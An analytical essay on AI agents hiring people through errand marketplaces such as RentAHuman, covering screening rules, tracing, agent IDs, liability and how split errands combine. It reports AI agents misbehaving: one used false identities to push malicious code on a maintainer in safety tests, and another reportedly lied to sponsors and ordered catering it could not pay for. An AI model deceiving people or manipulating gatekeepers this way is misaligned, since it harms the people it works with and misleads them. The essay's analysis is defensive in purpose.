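People might be warier if they knew that software was giving the orders. Researchers tested this in four experiments with 1,701 participants. In the first, 491 people recruited on Mechanical Turk played a human-resources officer at a company that had to cut salaries. They read about a 28-year-old assistant with a two-year-old child and suggested a pay cut of up to $5,000. Then their supervisor told them to cut the salary by $4,151, saying that single parents take more days off. For some participants the supervisor was a senior human-resources specialist, and for others it was an AI program. Both had power over the participant's evaluations and promotion.

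Across the series, participants followed the human's unethical instruction more closely than the AI's. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people also follow good moral advice less when it comes from an AI. They attribute this to people worrying less about how an AI will judge them. If so, people may be ignoring AI instructions in general rather than judging which ones are harmful. Compliance also rose when the AI supervisor seemed more human.

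This reluctance can protect people only if they know who is hiring them. On RentAHuman in February, they usually didn't, since even listings posted through a programming interface were labelled "human". Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that the marketplace require accurate labels and show how each listing was posted. A truthful label might put off some applicants, but the experiments don't provide an estimate of how many, because a boss who controls promotions is quite unlike a client who pays $25 once.

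### Talking round a worker who has doubts

An AI agent could try to overcome this reluctance through persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust persuasion tests in which the subjects have little to lose. In a more demanding test, Hackenburg and colleagues (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. They also found that AI out-persuaded debate champions.

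This weakens the claim that AI can't be more persuasive than trained humans, but it doesn't show that AI could recruit people for harmful errands. A donor can feel good about giving and risks only the gift, whereas someone who copies a stranger's card details may be committing a crime. Also, if a canvasser persuaded one person in a hundred, an AI three times as effective would still fail with 97.

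Persuasion might matter most when a worker asks what an errand is for. A human organiser with a thousand workers would struggle to answer them all, but software could give each one a plausible explanation. A donation experiment doesn't measure whether workers would believe it. Most organisers may not need a convincing explanation, because in the crowd-work experiments a third of people complied with a visibly harmful request when offered five cents, without any attempt to persuade them.

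### What marketplaces screen out

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abusive listings on RentAHuman into six classes.

| Class | Listings | Median pay | What the poster wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Accounts on other services, often in bulk |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Someone to pass as another person at work |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photographs, phone checks or facts about a place or person |
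| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Paid followers and comments |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | A way past another service's security check |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Sign-ups that earn the poster a bonus |

Most of this is online fraud of a familiar kind, and little of it involves going anywhere.

To test whether the marketplace could have caught such listings, the researchers wrote seven simple rules that searched for certain words or checked numbers such as the pay and the places available. They applied the rules afterwards to all 303 listings. The rules flagged 52, and the researchers judged 51 of those to be abusive.

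RentAHuman seems to have had no comparable check. Listings that openly asked for a hundred accounts stayed up until they ended, though a few lines of code would have found them. Several problematic listings carried the site's "certified" badge.

The score of 51 out of 52 is less reliable than it looks. The six classes add up to only 35 listings, and the paper doesn't explain where the other 16 abusive ones belong. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the listings, as a safeguard against circularity. This kept the rules from shaping most of the labels, but it also meant that the researchers wrote the rules knowing the answers and tested them on the same listings. They added two borderline listings to the abusive group after the rules flagged them, and they left obvious tests and spam out of the count of false alarms. The exercise shows that the marketplace had missed easy cases,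 but not how well the rules would work on new listings.

One rule, which checked for many openings at low pay, flagged 35 of the 52. It is good at finding bulk online campaigns but is little help in detecting a single errand in the street.

The marketplace did have other filters by the summer. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a July 2026 commentary, an Iranian lawyer describes signing up and learning that paid tasks were not available in his country. The site was therefore checking where workers came from, but that check does not screen what clients want done.

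Evidence from older task websites suggests that enforcement varies widely. For the US Federal Trade Commission, Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino examined three small sites over a month in early 2020 in *Bad Job*. They collected 2,609 campaigns, of which 1,526 aimed to influence search results and 1,300 to inflate something's popularity on social media. Many did both. Workers completed at least 93,254 tasks for a total of about $13,190, or 14 cents each. The researchers call this work "potentially abusive" because they couldn't always tell what a client intended.

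Wang and colleagues estimated that the abusive share of campaigns on Mechanical Turk fell from 41% in 2010 to 12% in 2011, while on four smaller American sites it was between 70% and 95%. If Amazon's policing caused the fall, a marketplace that enforces its rules can remove much of the abuse. The organisers of abusive campaigns can still move to a site that doesn't enforce its rules, though they may find fewer workers there.

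### The people an errand touches

A worker who has agreed to an errand may still have to get past a receptionist or guard, who gets none of the fee, answers to a different employer, and usually has a reason to care what the worker is trying to do. In the 2010 experiment, by contrast, the paid worker could dismiss the Windows warning with a click.

In 2026 tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an AI agent used false identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared program, rejected the code.

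The maintainer was better placed to stop the harm than a hired worker would be. Reviewing code was the maintainer's job, and the harmful code was there to inspect. The agent also needed this particular person's approval, whereas someone hiring a photographer can ask the next applicant if one refuses. This is why a gatekeeper can be harder to get around than a worker. But one refusal in a test doesn't show how often gatekeepers succeed, and maintainers who have less time or face better-disguised code might do worse.

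The people workers contact may also notice patterns that no worker can see. Seven RentAHuman listings asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Each worker would have made one unremarkable call, but the library's staff might have wondered why strangers kept asking the same question. They could notice a pattern only because several errands involved the same place. If a thousand shops get one errand each, no shopkeeper will see one. Many errands also involve no contact with anyone, as may happen when a worker photographs a shopfront from across the road.

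### One harmless piece

The main objection to relying on workers to notice a harmful purpose is that an errand can be harmless in itself. The JURIST commentary imagines a client who wants to learn someone's daily movements and has an AI agent hire a different person for each observation. Each worker reports one ordinary fact, and only the agent and its client have enough of the facts to see the pattern. The commentary argues that nobody running the marketplace would have enough information to recognize it either.

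The crowd-work experiments support the first half of this argument. When the answer was plausible, workers typed "sun" as instructed as readily as they did the plain task, and they copied the obviously fake card almost as readily. They became reluctant only when they could see the harm, so hiring more conscientious people would not solve the problem.

Trained observers have the same difficulty. Mehta and Deshkumar's reconnaissance class includes the calls to the library and a photograph of a glacier with its location attached, and they also marked the soft-drink delivery in Barcelona as security-relevant. Any of these could be part of a harmful plan, but the paper doesn't show that any were. A marketplace that rejected every listing of this kind would turn away many honest customers. Some errands do look bad on their own, such as a listing that asked a worker to track down a named person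 in San Francisco and approach them face to face, and a worker's judgement could still help in those cases.

The best reply to the objection is that whoever sees many pieces should scrutinize them, and a marketplace is well placed to do so. The RentAHuman account behind the rapid run of 20 listings used three display names, so a worker might have taken it for three clients, but the marketplace's records linked the listings. On Microworkers, the largest of the three sites that Yeung and colleagues studied, a single employer had posted 1,033 of the 2,382 campaigns, many of them nearly identical. The company that runs either site could search all its listings, while a worker sees only one. The JURIST commentary is probably right that nobody on the marketplace's side looks at the whole, but the company could change that by making different choices about staff and software.

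Even many listings viewed together don't reveal their purpose. A company that wants 10,000 shopfront photographs for a directory and a gang looking for shops to rob could post similar listings. But a marketplace that notices them can ask the client who they are and why they want the photographs, and can hold the money until they answer, which gives it much more leverage than a lone worker with a $25 job.

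An organiser may also split the work among firms, using a courier for one piece, a marketplace for another and a phone call for a third. Each firm then sees only a fragment, so its checks fail for the same reason a worker's do. Mehta and Deshkumar would therefore put some of the scrutiny in the software that connects an agent to a marketplace, which would require a person's approval before the agent could post in a high-risk category. This is a sensible place for a check, because the agent must have the whole goal in order to divide it into errands.

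Owner approval of listings works best when the owner is honest and the agent is misbehaving. An owner with a harmful purpose will approve the listing, leaving only the chance that the AI model refuses to plan the errands or that the company supplying it notices. The model may be a weaker check than a person, since machines are often more willing than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

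## Can an errand be traced back to whoever ordered it?

If a harmful errand gets past the worker, the marketplace and everyone the worker meets, investigators may still trace it to its organiser afterwards. Optimists who call hired labour traceable are right that an errand leaves records, but how far investigators can follow those records depends on who holds them and whether the organiser ever had to give a real name.

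### The records one errand leaves

Suppose the photograph of the shopfront was for a burglar, and after the burglary the police learn that someone was paid to take it. Six kinds of record might help them find out who ordered it.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's account | Marketplace | Name, location, where the pay went | A legal demand, unless the profile is public |
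| Organiser's account | Marketplace | Listings, type of login, contact details | A legal demand, though the listings may be public |
| Payment | Bank, card company or cryptocurrency exchange | Who paid and who received the money | A legal demand, possibly in another country |
| Messages | Marketplace or chat app, and both parties | The instructions and any reason the organiser gave | The worker's cooperation, or usually a warrant |
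| Location data | Phone company, app makers, sometimes the photograph file | Where the worker was, and when | The file itself, or usually a warrant |
| AI logs | The company that runs the model, or the organiser | What the owner asked for and what the agent planned | Usually a warrant, and logs that still exist |

The legal requirements for obtaining the marketplace's records differ between countries, but some records are available without a legal demand. In February 2026, anyone could download RentAHuman's listings without logging in, including each listing's text, price, location, posting time and an identifier for the poster.

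Payment records have probably become more useful since then. RentAHuman's early workers needed a cryptocurrency wallet, but the lawyer who joined the site for JURIST's commentary found that it used ordinary card and bank transfers. Banks have to check who their customers are and keep records for set periods. Even in February, only 13 of the 303 listings quoted a price in a cryptocurrency, though that doesn't prove how anyone paid.

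The AI logs are the record most likely to show what the photograph was for. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper about AI agents that hire people for crimes, argues that courts can order chat logs to be preserved, so a user cannot escape by deleting them. Its precedent is the New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft, a civil copyright case. A preservation order also protects only logs that exist, and an organiser who runs an openly available model on their own computer leaves none with an AI company.

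### The worker, the other errands and the organiser

Investigators will usually find it easiest to identify the worker. The photographer had to stand across the road from the shop, where cameras or neighbours may have noticed them, and had to give the marketplace payment details. An unwitting worker has no reason to hide, and may hand over the messages as soon as the police explain what happened.

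Krook points out that if nobody can identify the user behind an agent, the worker may be the only identifiable person in the case, and the police will have a strong incentive to hold somebody responsible.

Finding the photographer doesn't reveal whether the same organiser paid for pictures of 40 other shops. To link the errands, investigators need to find something the errands have in common. In the February sample, the 99 listings posted through a programming interface or MCP came from 28 sets of login credentials. Mehta and Deshkumar also found accounts that shared template text, and listings that contained web addresses for returning results. If listings from two accounts direct results to the same address, an investigator has good reason to suspect a single organiser.

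Errands are harder to trace when an organiser spreads them over several firms. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a login token works for only one service, so it can't link an agent's activity at a marketplace to its activity at a courier company. Internet addresses aren't a reliable link either, because they can change and several people can share one.

Even if investigators link all 40 errands to one account, they may not know who owns it. Some services have only a pseudonym for a customer, and the name on an account may be that of a shell company. Hired errands still leave records, because the agent needs a marketplace account and a source of money. Krook's claim that the online actions of agents without identifiers would leave no paper trail therefore overstates the problem for these errands. Even if the records lead only to a false name, they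 can help the marketplace block the account and link its errands.

### How long the tracing takes

The police start investigating when the shopkeeper reports the burglary. They have to discover that somebody paid for a photograph, find the photographer, and ask the marketplace, the bank and perhaps an AI company for records, possibly in three countries. If they identify the organiser four months later, a court can punish the burglary, but the trail would have prevented it only if the risk of arrest had deterred the organiser.

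The risk of being traced matters less to some organisers than to others. A local business owner has much more to lose than someone in a country that refuses to extradite suspects. An organiser who can achieve their goal with one errand may not mind if the police identify them afterwards. An AI agent that acts against its owner's wishes can't go to prison, though its owner may supervise it for fear of prosecution.

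Tracing can still prevent harm when the organiser needs many errands. If a plan takes 40 errands, and the marketplace links the first five within a day and freezes the account, the other 35 won't happen. The marketplace doesn't need a court order, because it already holds the records. But somebody has to look while the errands are still going on, and small errands may not cause any harm that a victim would notice and report.

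### RentAHuman's labels

RentAHuman's listings contained useful information that didn't reach the people who needed it. Each listing in the February sample included an identifier for the poster, which began with a different prefix depending on whether the poster had connected through MCP, the programming interface or the website. Mehta and Deshkumar concluded that RentAHuman's server assigned the prefix according to the type of login, so posters could not choose it. By this measure, 47 listings came through MCP, 52 through the programming interface and 204 through the website.

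Workers saw only the public label, which was "human" for 300 of the 303 listings. Anyone who downloaded the listings and understood the prefixes could see that about a third had come through software.

The identifier's prefix shows how a listing arrived but not who ordered it. The full identifier helps link errands by showing which listings came from the same login, but investigators would have to ask RentAHuman who was behind that login.

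Still, the prefix is better evidence than the label because the server created it automatically at login. If an agent sends its own name with a request, that name is evidence as weak as the label. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that an attacker could copy the name.

### Giving each agent an ID

The 2024 paper proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent. The ID would contain a unique string of characters and information about the instance, such as documentation for the underlying system and past incidents. It could also list the agent that created the instance and any agents the instance had created. The company running the agent could sign the ID digitally to make it hard to forge.

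Chan and colleagues illustrate this with scam phone calls. A user tells an agent to run the scam, and the agent creates several others, perhaps hosted by different AI companies, to make the calls. Each gives its ID to the telephone company, which stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police use the IDs to find the AI companies and obtain their logs, with a warrant if necessary. The police can then follow the links between the IDs from the agents that made the calls to the original agent and its user.

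The same system could work for errands. If 40 agents each hired one photographer, the marketplace's records would show that all 40 had the same parent. Chan and colleagues include crowdwork platforms among the services that might require IDs, because an AI system that can contact people and persuade them to act could have much more impact.

The researchers acknowledge that IDs have limits. In the scam example, the police could instead ask internet providers to trace the agents' addresses, so IDs might only save time. Users could also avoid IDs by running the agents themselves or choosing an AI company that doesn't issue IDs, unless the telephone company required one. A person could lend an ID to someone else, and if an attacker used another person's ID, the police might accuse an innocent user, so the researchers warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. They recommend limited experiments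 and would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with a cap on how much those agents can do.

An ID of this kind identifies an agent but not necessarily its owner. The 2025 paper therefore adds "identity binding", which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent. Chan and colleagues compare this to car registration, which links a number plate to a person. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when there was good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. However, anyone who holds the names could leak them, and the researchers warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

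They also discuss certificates that vouch for an agent's properties, but note that TRUSTe, later renamed TrustARC, certified websites' privacy policies often without checking them. A 2009 study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The "certified" badge on some of RentAHuman's abusive listings suggests that its certification may be unreliable too.

According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), identity schemes for agents were still at an early stage, and it was too soon to say whether they would work at scale.

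### The card networks' schemes

Payment companies have since applied similar ideas to purchases. In October 2025, Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants use cryptography to tell Visa-approved agents from malicious bots. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, which combines the customer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. The customer has to complete a biometric check before the agent can buy anything. Mastercard and Visa now chair a FIDO working group that is developing common specifications based on this work.

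By July 2026, agents were making live purchases from independent European merchants, and more than 30 card issuers were taking part, according to Visa (2026). Each payment was linked to a verified cardholder and an explicit instruction. On 18 November, Visa extended the programme to merchants and payment processors. It has over 140 participants, who are still testing such transactions. An earlier Visa release had the phrase "Mainstream Adoption in 2026" in its title. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, was more cautious on the company's third-quarter earnings call. He said the market was in its "early days" and volumes were not yet significant, though they were growing every week, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

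If an organiser used one of these schemes to pay for an errand, investigators could learn who authorised the payment, as they often can with an ordinary card payment because the bank knows its customer. The schemes mainly add evidence of what the customer told the agent to do. But an instruction to buy photographs of shops needn't include why the customer wants them.

The schemes' coverage is also limited. The merchants that Visa named in July included a travel site and several retailers, but no errand marketplace. An organiser who wants to avoid the schemes can also post the listings personally and pay by ordinary card.

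It also isn't clear who would bear the loss if an agent exceeded its instructions. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that when *Fortune* asked Mastercard who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, the company pointed to the Verifiable Intent record but did not say who would ultimately pay.

### Using someone who doesn't know

Once the police have a name, they need a crime to charge. Under the innocent agent doctrine, if an organiser gets a criminal act carried out by someone who does not know what the act is, the law treats the organiser as the one who committed the crime. "Agent" here means a human being who acts for someone else. The legal scholar Glanville Williams compared the unknowing person to "a puppet".

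Krook, who writes mainly about UK law, illustrates the doctrine with the old case of *Saunders and Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, although he had not given the child the apple himself. His wife was not guilty, because she didn't know about the poison.

A worker who does know about the crime can be guilty as an accessory, meaning someone who helps or encourages it. An English court held in 1950 that an accessory must know at least the "essential matters" of the offence. Krook thinks a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking might also be liable. On that view, the photographer is safe if she asks no questions because the job looks ordinary, but she might be liable if she asks none because she suspects a crime.

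The JURIST commentary asks whom a prosecutor could blame if an AI agent split the surveillance of one person among many workers, and the doctrine answers part of that question. The author doubts that a prosecutor could blame the agent, because it has no legal identity; the workers, because they knew too little; or the marketplace, if its terms disclaim responsibility. That leaves the client who gave the original instruction. Krook thinks a user who intends a crime and has an agent arrange it is clearly liable, even if hired workers do everything else. The hard part for the prosecutor is finding the client and proving what they intended.

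### Krook's responsibility gap

Criminal liability is harder to assign when nobody intended the crime. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register the company and organise its meetings. Krook argues that the user lacks criminal intent, the developer did not foresee the scheme, and the agent is not a legal person. The workers are liable only if they knew about the scheme, and they may not have.

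He examines five scenarios and considers the liability of four parties in each.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime its user didn't want | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, through negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
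| Several users instruct the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents share the work | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Of the 20 outcomes Krook counts, a party is clearly liable in one, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and the party is not liable in nine. This count overstates the liability gap. Five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, which can't be liable in any scenario, and that leaves a victim without justice only if no one else is liable either. The scenario with the unidentified user is mostly a problem of evidence, since a user who intended the crime would be liable if the police could identify them. Better records would help there more than new offences.

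The pyramid scheme is the strongest case for a gap, but a user who wanted the scheme could also falsely claim that the agent thought of it. The agent's logs or a record of its instructions could settle the matter if the user had explicitly asked for the scheme, but not if they had only typed "make me lots of money".

### The remedies and their problems

Krook rejects punishing the AI agent. If a court banned one instance, the user could open another, and if it banned the whole model, every other user would suffer. He thinks IDs don't solve this, because a new instance would get a new ID. He is more sympathetic to a proposal by other scholars to group all of one person's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that courts could fine or bankrupt, although he sees problems with that too.

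For users, Krook considers requiring a person to approve the agent's decisions, but an agent may make hundreds of them, and people who supervise software tend to start trusting it too much. He also suggests strict liability (liability without proof of intent or carelessness) for risks that are common knowledge. His model is the UK's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable for the damage it does. But he acknowledges that an agent may never have misbehaved before, so its user would have had no reason to think it dangerous. He also proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI model's safeguards, but this could apply to researchers who do so to test them.

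Krook would hold developers strictly liable when their agents cause society-wide harm, as the law does with some chemical pollution. Thousands of employees may contribute to a product without any one of them intending harm, so he would also let courts infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as Australian courts have done. He concedes that developers have tried for more than twenty years to eliminate attacks on AI models without succeeding, so strict liability might punish companies for something they are already trying to prevent.

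His proposals for workers are the hardest to reconcile with the innocent agent doctrine. He expects courts to develop a duty to take reasonable care when working for AI agents, so that a worker who accepted a huge transfer of money without checking would be negligent. That seems fair when a request looks suspicious. But he also proposes strict liability for workers where a risk is common knowledge, and courts could then convict people whom the doctrine now protects. If most people came to know that agents sometimes hire photographers for burglars, an honest photographer might be liable for taking an ordinary picture. She could do little to protect herself, because a burglar's request would look the same as a legitimate one.

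Organisers in other countries are a further problem. Krook notes that the UK has already extended its laws on bribery, fraud and money laundering to some conduct abroad, and suggests doing the same for crimes that AI agents facilitate. British prosecutors would still need the other country's help to obtain records and bring the organiser to court.

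## When do many small errands add up to a large effect?

How much an organiser can achieve with cheap but unreliable workers depends on how their errands combine. A directory of 10,000 shopfront photographs has only a small gap if one photograph never arrives, but a lamp being moved across town by four strangers won't arrive if one of them drops out.

In an additive goal, such as a price survey, every errand contributes a little. A threshold goal needs a minimum number of errands, as with a petition that the authorities will consider only once 10,000 people have signed it. In a chained goal, every errand must succeed, as with a street concert that can't go ahead without the permit, the loudspeaker and the singer.

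### Surveys and crowds

Suppose an organiser pays people to note the price of a bag of rice in 400 shops, and that prices have a standard deviation of 20 cents. The standard error, which measures how far the survey's average is likely to be from the true one, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of shops, or 1 cent. If 80 workers never reply, it rises to about 1.1 cents. Losing a fifth of the errands therefore barely reduces accuracy, unless the missing shops have something in common. If all 80 missing shops are in the poorest district, the average will be wrong however carefully everyone else works.

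Most of the hiring that researchers could see on RentAHuman in February 2026 served additive goals. By the higher of their two counts, Mehta and Deshkumar found 295 filled places, 194 of them in nine listings that were mostly social media campaigns. In a campaign for followers, each new follower adds one to the total, and the poster can stop at any number. Another 42 places were in listings for a single person.

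A goal that requires a minimum number of workers calls for hiring more than that minimum. Suppose a film director needs 100 extras for a crowd scene, and each person hired has an 80% chance of turning up. Hiring exactly 100 people will almost certainly leave the director short. Hiring 125 gives a little better than an even chance of getting enough, and hiring 140 gives about a 99% chance. A modest surplus is enough because any extra can stand in for any other.

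Missing a threshold doesn't always ruin a plan. In May 2025, four AI agents in a public experiment decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 people came to a San Francisco park that June, none of them hired to attend. The guests still heard the story and voted on how it should continue.

### Millions of small observations

Premise Data, a San Francisco company launched in 2013, has sold errands whose results add up on a much larger scale than RentAHuman. Its phone app pays people to answer surveys, photograph public places and record prices. In June 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that Premise was also working for the US military and foreign governments, and that it didn't tell users which client wanted their data.

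Premise said that more than three million people had completed over 100 million tasks or surveys in five years, or about 33 each. One user in Afghanistan told the Journal that a task typically paid about 25 cents, a hundredth of the median fee on RentAHuman. The US Air Force paid Premise $1.4 million in 2019, enough for 5.6 million tasks at 25 cents each. Workers certainly didn't receive all of that money, but the fee per task was clearly not a major obstacle.

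Premise (2021) objected to the Journal's use of the word "unwitting". The company said it tells contributors that it will pay for their data, own it and sell it. It added that market research firms rarely name the end customer because this could bias the results. Both accounts can be true because a contributor may know that Premise sells data without knowing that an army is buying it. The Journal also described a 2019 proposal for US special operations forces in Afghanistan, under which tasks should "safeguard true intent". Premise replied that the document described only potential capabilities.

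The company later confirmed part of the story in court. Its chief executive, Maury Blackman, acknowledged in an August 2023 declaration that it had clients in the military and intelligence sectors, Poulson reported in an online newsletter. Blackman asked the court to keep the clients' identities secret, arguing in part that disclosure could endanger people simply for having the app on their phones.

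Premise is good evidence that a firm can gather small observations cheaply from people who don't know the client. It is much weaker evidence of a large effect, because what the military clients learned and whether they acted on it are secret. Blackman's own examples of influence were civilian ones, in which he said the data had helped governments understand vaccine hesitancy and gang activity in Honduras. Premise also said that surveys about public opinion and daily life made up 90% of its work, so most of the 100 million tasks probably had nothing to do with armies.

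### Ten errands that must all succeed

Chained goals are much harder to achieve when workers are unreliable. If a street concert requires ten errands, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The organiser can hire more than one person for each errand. With three people, the errand fails only if all three fail, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The chance that all ten errands succeed is then 92%, at three times the cost.

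Hiring more people also raises the chance that someone reports the job, perhaps because the listing looks odd or they think the concert has no permit. If each person hired has a 2% chance of prompting a report, the chance of at least one report is 18% with ten people and 45% with 30. The last column of the table assumes a single report stops the concert.

| People per errand | People hired | All ten errands succeed | At least one report | All succeed with no report |
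|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11% | 18% | 9% |
| 2 | 20 | 66% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 30 | 92% | 45% | 50% |
| 4 | 40 | 98% | 55% | 44% |

Under that assumption, hiring a fourth person for each errand does more harm than good. The result depends heavily on the 2% reporting rate, which is only an illustration. If 10% of workers reported the job, the chance that at least one of 30 people would report it would be 96%. Extra hiring helps most with errands that nobody minds and is close to useless when many workers find the errand suspicious.

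The organiser can save money by hiring a replacement only when someone fails. With up to three attempts per errand, the chance of completing all ten is still 92%, but the organiser hires an average of 12.4 people instead of 30, and the chance of a report is 22%. Replacing people takes time, which the organiser may have when printing programmes but not when someone has to switch on the loudspeaker at seven o'clock.

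A real project can survive a failed step if someone finds a substitute. The agents in the 2025 experiment tried to book a venue without having any money, and one venue they negotiated with cost $7,500. The people running the experiment eventually told them to choose a park. The agents also spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had invented. A member of the public pointed out that the sign-up form didn't work, and a volunteer read the story aloud. The whole effort took 33 days, according to AI Digest's timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. Without human help, those agents would probably have failed, although models have improved a great deal since then.

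An agent called Gaskell organised a technology meetup in Manchester in April 2026. About 50 people came, even though Gaskell had tried to arrange £1,426.20 of catering that it couldn't pay for, according to *AI Agents Lied to Sponsors and That's the Point*, which relays a Guardian report. The catering errand failed, but the meetup didn't depend on it. When a goal requires a chain of errands, the organiser needs to know which ones are essential, and there are usually fewer of these than a first list suggests.

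Another way to shorten a chain is to employ people who do many of the errands themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna, an AI agent running a San Francisco shop, hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. Someone who turns up every day can fix a mistake that ten strangers could not. But an employee also sees much more of the plan than a stranger who does one errand, which makes it harder for an organiser to hide its purpose.

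### When errands fail together

The concert arithmetic assumes that errands succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that only a storm can stop the workers, and that there is a 20% chance of a storm that keeps everybody at home. Each errand still has an 80% chance of success, but now they all succeed or all fail. With ten workers, the concert goes ahead 80% of the time, compared with 11% if the errands were independent. With 30 workers the chance is still 80%, because a storm would keep the extra people at home too.

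Dependence therefore helps an organiser who hires one person per errand and removes the benefit of hiring spares. The marketplace can make errands fail together, as the storm does. If there is a 10% chance that it closes the organiser's account before the concert, no amount of hiring through that account can raise the chance of success above 90%. With three people per errand, the chance of success is 83%.

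A shared cause stopped Premise's workers in Yemen, where the company was helping the United Nations housing agency assess damaged buildings. Contributors weren't doing the task, and when Premise asked why, they said the area was unsafe. The company halted the work. Offering the task to three times as many people wouldn't have helped much, because all of them would have faced the same danger.

Ukraine provides a clearer example. In February 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion began, a Ukrainian military leader claimed that Russia was using the Premise app to collect data about targets. NBC Bay Area reported that the company called this "unequivocally false" and suspended its activities in the country. Premise (2022) said that a law enforcement body, which it did not name, had found the claim untrue. On 1 March Google restored the app to its store, and the next day Premise announced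 that its tasks would resume, starting with surveys on needs such as food, water and displacement.

One accusation stopped every errand in Ukraine for several days, including price surveys, no matter how well the workers were doing them. An organiser who had spread a plan across a thousand contributors there would still have had a single point of failure.

### One report among many

A report about one errand can stop a whole plan only if somebody connects it to the others. In 2019, Premise users in Ukraine were photographing fields and farms near Odesa and Kyiv. Armed soldiers chased one contributor away from a field beside a military checkpoint, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Gig App Gathering Data for US Military, Others Prompts Safety Concerns*. Premise said that it deleted the task immediately. The photographs were for a research project funded by the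 US Defense Department, according to IAPP's *Data collection through mobile app raises safety concerns* (2022). Unlike the 2022 accusation, which named the company, the soldiers' encounter involved one person in one field, and nothing about that person would have revealed the rest of the project.

Suppose only one report in five reaches someone who can connect it with the other errands. With 30 people working on the concert, the chance that at least one report affects the whole plan falls from 45% to 11%. If every report reaches the same office but nobody looks for a pattern until a second report arrives, the chance is 12%. How much anyone compares the reports can therefore matter as much as how many workers speak up.

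A marketplace could find some of these connections without waiting for reports. Mehta and Deshkumar found 55 groups of listings with nearly identical titles in their sample of 303. Similar titles are only a first clue, since honest clients also reuse wording, and many people may copy the same successful listing.

Recognising that errands belong to the same plan matters most when the goal is chained. If the marketplace closes one essential errand for a concert and the organiser can't replace it in time, the concert can't go ahead. Losing one errand hardly affects a price survey. To do much damage to an additive plan like the survey, the marketplace has to find most of the errands or close the account that posted them.

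### Making the splitting a crime

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades, because a criminal can divide a suspicious sum into ordinary-looking deposits. In the United States, a bank must report a cash deposit of more than $10,000, and must add together deposits made on the same day if it knows they are for the same person. Anyone who makes smaller deposits to avoid the report commits an offence called structuring. This applies even if the money was obtained legally, so prosecutors needn't prove an underlying crime.

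This model is attractive for errands because the purpose of a set of harmless jobs is the hardest thing to prove about them. It would also address a weakness in Mehta and Deshkumar's screening rules. They acknowledge that a poster could escape the rule about many openings at low pay by splitting one big listing into several small ones. A marketplace could forbid splitting a job to avoid review, and close the accounts of posters who did it, without having to prove that the job was harmful.

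The banking record is a reason for caution. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the US tax agency, reported in 2017 that the agency had enforced the structuring law mainly against people who split deposits of money from legal sources, rather than the criminals the law was meant for. The agency had said in 2014 that it would stop most seizures of such money. The finding doesn't show how many launderers the law deters, because people who give up on a plan leave no suspicious deposits to count.

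Splitting would be harder to police for errands than for cash. A bank can add up deposits and compare the total with a limit, but there is no obvious way to total three photographs, a parcel and a phone call. Honest organisers also have good reasons to split their work. A directory publisher has to divide 10,000 photographs among many people, while someone with $12,000 in cash can usually deposit it in one trip. A ban would have to target splitting intended to evade a specific check, so a marketplace would first need a check that people have reason to evade.

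### The mosaic argument

Governments also argue that harmless pieces can add up to something dangerous, and they use this argument to keep records secret. American lawyers call it the mosaic theory. The Department of the Navy's *Mosaic or compilation response*, an entry in US rules on releasing records, defines it as the idea that "apparently harmless pieces of information when assembled together could reveal a damaging picture".

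Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls this uncontroversial as a statement of fact. It becomes a problem when officials use it to argue for withholding a particular document. David Pozen, then a Yale law student about to publish an article on the theory, explained why in a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. Almost any piece of information could become dangerous when combined with another, so the reasoning has no natural limit. It is also nearly impossible to rebut, because the government can point to unknown enemies who might use the information in unknown ways.

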